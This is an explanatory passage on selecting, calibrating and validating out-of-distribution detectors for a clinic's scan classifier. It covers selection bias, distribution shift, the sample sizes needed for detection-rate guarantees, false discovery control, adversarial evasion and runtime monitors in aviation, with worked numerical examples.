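Suppose the clinic sets the thresholds of 300 useless candidates with the same 999 scans, then picks the candidate that flags the most scans in a large deployment sample. That rule works only if the candidates have equal false alarm rates, but the true rates vary, so it favours a candidate whose threshold is too low by chance. If the candidates' errors were independent, the winner's false alarm rate would be about 2%, twice the target. Real candidates share the calibration scans and often behave alike, so the increase would usually be smaller.

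*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) studies the same mistake with prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability. Choosing the model with the smallest sets and calibrating it on the same data makes the sets miss the right answer too often. With 300 candidates, 999 calibration points and a target error rate of 1%, a bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla, cited in the paper, allows an error rate of up to 7.6%. The same arithmetic applies to alarms, because prediction sets and alarms both use a threshold set at a high quantile of held-out scores.

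*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) finds the problem in AutoMS, a 2022 method for choosing outlier detectors, which reuses the chosen detector's p-values without adjustment.

Splitting the data is the simplest remedy. The clinic chooses a detector with one set of normal scans and calibrates it with another, which it leaves untouched until the detector and all its settings are final. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) splits its data this way and discards the scans used for selection before any further evaluation. Scans of the same patient resemble each other, so all of a patient's scans should go into the same set. Splitting leaves fewer scans for each purpose. For prediction sets, Liang and colleagues offer a correction that makes splitting unnecessary.

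### When normal scans change

The guarantee depends on new normal scans coming from the same distribution as the calibration scans. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and a software update raises them all by half a standard deviation. The false alarm rate then rises from 1% to 3.4%. A shift of a full standard deviation would raise it to 9.2%. After each such change, the clinic needs a newly checked set of normal scans.

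Outliers hidden among the calibration scans usually have the opposite effect and make the monitor flag too few scans. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that this happens when outliers tend to score higher than normal inputs. For example, if ten of the 999 scans are outliers and have the ten highest scores, the 990th score belongs to an outlier, and the monitor flags only scans that score above it. Hidden outliers with unusually low scores can instead push the false alarm rate above its target.

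### What it takes to bound the detection rate

Calibration gives no information about missed outliers. A detector that scores scans at random can have a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, but it will also detect only 1% of outliers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which builds a detector from a generative model of normal data, notes that a worse model should miss more outliers even though the false alarm rate stays under control. By the two-region argument, more normal scans would not help estimate how many outliers are missed.

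If a monitor's true detection rate is below 99%, the probability that it catches all of $n$ randomly drawn real outliers is less than $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=299$. Catching all 299 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 99%. With one miss, the same conclusion requires 473 outliers.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Outliers needed, no misses | Outliers needed, one miss |
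|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The outliers must be a random sample of those the monitor will encounter in use. Testing on 299 CT scans does not show how well it detects stroke lesions, and 299 scans with the same software fault may be little more informative than one.

The 299 outliers must also be new to the selection process. Suppose each of 300 candidates catches 98% of outliers and they make independent errors. Each has only a 0.24% chance of catching all 299, but the chance that at least one does is about even. A clinic that tested all 300 and kept one with a perfect record could easily conclude that it had shown 99% detection, although the detector catches only 98%.

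Guarantees based on proxy outliers have the same gap. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) bounds the error of detectors trained with a separate collection of outliers, but the bound depends on the shift between the training data and real inputs, which the clinic cannot measure.

### A guarantee that uses unlabelled data

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, do guarantee a detection rate without labelled outliers. They need a clean sample, an unlabelled sample that contains outliers, and an upper limit on the share of outliers in it. Let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ be the shares of normal, unlabelled and outlying inputs that score at most $s$. With $p$ again the share of outliers, the earlier mixture formula rearranges to

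$$F_a(s)=\frac{F_m(s)-(1-p)F_0(s)}{p}.$$

The clinic can estimate everything on the right except $p$, which it has to supply. It then picks the highest threshold at which the estimate of $F_a$ is no more than, say, 5%. With enough data, the monitor will miss at most about 5% of outliers.

To limit the extra misses from sampling error to a share $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, each sample needs more than

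$$n=\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-p}{p}\right)^2$$

inputs. To guarantee 90% detection with 95% confidence, allowing 5% for the threshold and 5% for sampling error, the clinic would need about 71,000 scans in each sample if 20% of deployment scans were outliers. It would need 1.3 million if 5% were, which would take a clinic with 1,000 scans a month about 110 years.

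The formula is very conservative. In one test on artificial data with 5% outliers and a target of 98%, samples of 10,000 inputs gave an average detection rate of 96.5%. The theorem would have required about 1.5 million inputs to guarantee what the method achieved in 95 of 100 runs. Samples of 100 inputs gave an average detection rate of only 83%.

The guarantee holds for any detector when $p$ is known, but a poor detector needs a low threshold and so raises more false alarms. On six real datasets, isolation forests with a 95% detection target had false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%. This suggests setting each candidate's threshold for the same detection rate and choosing the one with the fewest false alarms. The clinic would still need fresh data to check the chosen detector.

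If the clinic knows only an upper limit on $p$, the detection guarantee still holds as long as outliers do not generally score lower than normal inputs. However, overestimating $p$ may raise the false alarm rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an overestimate of at most one percentage point raised it by 1 to 34 points.

The method also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the sample and that normal inputs stay the same. If a software update makes normal scans score higher, the formula counts the additional high scores as outliers. It then sets the threshold too high, and the monitor misses more outliers than the guarantee allows.

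### A high AUROC can hide poor detection

The detector with the better AUROC may be worse at the threshold the clinic will use. In the invented example below, scores for normal scans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Detector A scores all outliers two standard deviations higher on average. Detector B scores 80% of them five standard deviations higher and scores the other 20% no differently from normal scans.

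| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92 | 90 |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms | 88% | 84% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 64% | 81% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 80% |

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but detector B catches more than twice as many outliers at a 1% false alarm rate. Most of the selectors in earlier sections rank candidates by AUROC or average precision. A clinic that knows its threshold should rank them by detection rate at that threshold, even though this makes the comparison noisier when there are few test outliers.

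### Most alarms may be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an outlier, and the monitor flags 95% of outliers and 1% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 outliers and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, and staff who check about a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop checking carefully.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Calibrating a threshold for that rate takes at least 10,500 held-out normal scans, since the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. The stricter threshold would also miss more outliers.

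Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are really normal. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) does this while using a clean reference set and the unlabelled batch to choose a detector separately for each new input. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee after such a choice, so the method uses e-values instead. These are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for normal inputs, so a large value is evidence of an outlier. The paper's test cases include detecting malicious prompts to a language model with only benign prompts as a reference.

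This is one of the few methods that choose a detector without labels and still provide a guarantee. The guarantee is a limit on false discoveries, which a monitor that flags nothing also satisfies, and when outliers are rare the method may flag nothing. With 999 reference scans and a false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags none of 10,000 scans unless at least 100 of them have the lowest possible p-value, but the batch will contain only about one outlier if one scan in 10,000 is an outlier. The method can handle a change in normal inputs only if the user knows what the change is.

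### Severe outliers and deliberate evasion

A detection rate counts every outlier equally. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 outliers are misfiled heart scans, which a doctor would soon notice, and 50 are brain scans with tumours, which the classifier might label as cognitively normal. A detector that catches every heart scan and 80% of the tumours has a detection rate of 99%, but it misses ten tumours. A detector that catches 95% of each type has a lower detection rate but misses only two or three tumours. The clinic should set a separate target for each type of outlier, based on the harm that a miss would cause.

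Liu and colleagues note that a lower detection rate may be acceptable when outliers are rare, because few will be missed. If a single missed outlier would be a serious threat, they see little choice but to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

An attacker can look for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores below its threshold. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of manipulated images in roughly this way. The false alarm guarantee still holds under such an attack because normal inputs have not changed, but the detection rate can drop to zero. Catching 299 of 299 outliers in a test offers no protection, because an attacker's inputs are not random draws from the outliers in the test. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues say that their own guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings.

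Selection can make evasion easier. If the candidates and the selection rule are public, an attacker can repeat the selection and practise evading the detector it probably chose. A clinic that expects attacks should have people who know the chosen detector try to evade it before deployment. It should also limit how often outsiders can submit inputs and see whether they raise an alarm.

### Outliers are not the same as errors

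Even a perfect OOD detector would miss many of the classifier's mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's job is to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is OOD, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They simulated a perfect OOD detector for two networks and 27 OOD datasets. When the OOD images showed unfamiliar classes, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the missed errors were on ID images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones.

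These figures depend on how many OOD images the test contains. If 1% of the clinic's scans are outliers and the classifier is wrong on 6% of normal scans, 10,000 scans produce 100 errors on outliers and 594 on normal scans. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on outliers, which are 14% of the total.

A detector that does well at flagging OOD images would also reject correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a set of brightened photographs on which the classifier was still right about 80% of the time, compared with 94% on the originals. Flagging all the brightened photographs counts as success in OOD detection, but it discards mostly correct answers.

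Which detector looks best also depends on whether it is judged on detecting OOD images or on detecting the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings for the two tasks. One monitor draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside. It was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching OOD images. A simple version of it caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, when it was fitted only to training images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the share of its alarms that were real errors did not fall.

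The clinic can measure errors without any OOD data, because its normal scans come with diagnoses. It can find the classifier's mistakes on these scans and test which candidate flags the most. This does not show how the candidates would handle a tumour or a CT scan. The clinic also has a good reason to flag scans from a new scanner even if the classifier is right about them, since nobody has yet measured its accuracy there. The clinic therefore needs both tests.

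### Guidance and a test in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on runtime monitoring treats the input, the output and the "situation representation" as separate things to monitor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper takes the third to mean the system's internal representation of the scene. It argues that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the features the system relies on are absent.

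EASA also uses the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is designed to work, such as places, weather and times of day. The idea came from road vehicles, where it describes the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to operate safely. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor for such conditions and two others around a network that finds the runway in images of a landing:

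- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted range.
- The second flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges.
- The third flags unusual values near the network's output.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, and the network made an error on 20.2% of them.

| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of errors caught |
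|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Network's output values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their gains nearly add up. But the combined monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the combination was only slightly better than chance. Only the monitor of output values clearly beat chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

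The position check is still useful. It can enforce the design limits whether or not the network would fail outside them, and engineers can verify a fixed rule more easily than a learned score. The clinic could similarly read the scan type, body part and scanner model from each file's header. This would catch correctly labelled CT and heart scans before any detector runs, so the clinic could choose its detector for the harder cases.

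### Testing by type of hazard

The clinic can build a stress suite, a set of test inputs at several levels of severity for each hazard it can foresee. Dario and colleagues' second experiment shows why the results need to stay separate. They corrupted the runway images in five ways, and the table gives results at medium severity.

| Corruption | Errors caught, image properties | Correct images rejected, image properties | Errors caught, output values |
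|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99% | 98% | 28% |
| Defocus blur | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Fog | 76% | 79% | 22% |
| Frosted blur | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The monitor of image properties caught 78% of the errors on average, but it failed on frosted blur. It also rejected images the model got right at almost the same rate as images it got wrong, so it was detecting the corruption rather than the errors. The monitor of output values did better on uncorrupted images but caught only 6% of the errors caused by noise.

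To guard against a poor choice, a clinic can choose the candidate detector with the smallest worst-case regret over the hazards. The detection rates below are invented and assume a 1% false alarm rate.

| Hazard | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| New scanner | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| Faint lesion | 70% | 40% | 62% |
| **Average** | 70% | 76% | 75% |
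| **Worst regret (points)** | 50 | 30 | 18 |

B has the best average, but C is never more than 18 points behind the best candidate. Regret can be zero even when every candidate fails, so the clinic should also report the lowest detection rate. On frosted blur, for example, both monitors tested by Dario and colleagues caught only 16% of the errors. The suite also needs more than one version of each hazard, because Mondal and colleagues found that rankings can change with the collection of outliers.

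### Declining to choose

Sometimes the evidence does not show which candidate is best. MetaOOD has no way to abstain, but a clinic can add one by naming a default detector in advance and replacing it only if another candidate's lead is, say, more than twice its standard error. The default could be a combination of a few detectors with good records. If no candidate reaches the required detection rate on an important hazard, the clinic should have a person review every scan that might involve that hazard, or not use the classifier on such scans.

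### Learning from deployment

A few labels can show which of two detectors is better when unlabelled data cannot. If detectors A and B have the same false alarm rate, the clinic only needs to label the scans that one flags and the other does not. For example, if A alone flags 100 scans in a month and B alone flags another 100, experts can check those 200 and count the outliers in each group. This comparison needs no assumption about what outliers look like, but its result applies only to that month's outliers.

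Labelling alarms cannot reveal outliers that every detector missed. To find those, the clinic has to check a random sample of unflagged scans, which takes many labels when misses are rare. Suppose 10,000 scans include 100 outliers and the monitor catches 95 of them. A random check of 300 unflagged scans would find none of the five misses about 86% of the time. The clinic can improve its chances by checking more of the scans that scored just below the threshold, but it still needs some random checks to find outliers that the detector scores as normal.

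After an incident, the clinic has at least one real outlier that the monitor missed. It can add similar cases to the stress suite, run the selection again and calibrate the selected detector on new normal scans. It should not switch detectors just because another candidate would have caught that one scan. If the candidates' errors are independent, a candidate that catches only half of all outliers has an even chance of catching any outlier that a much better monitor missed.
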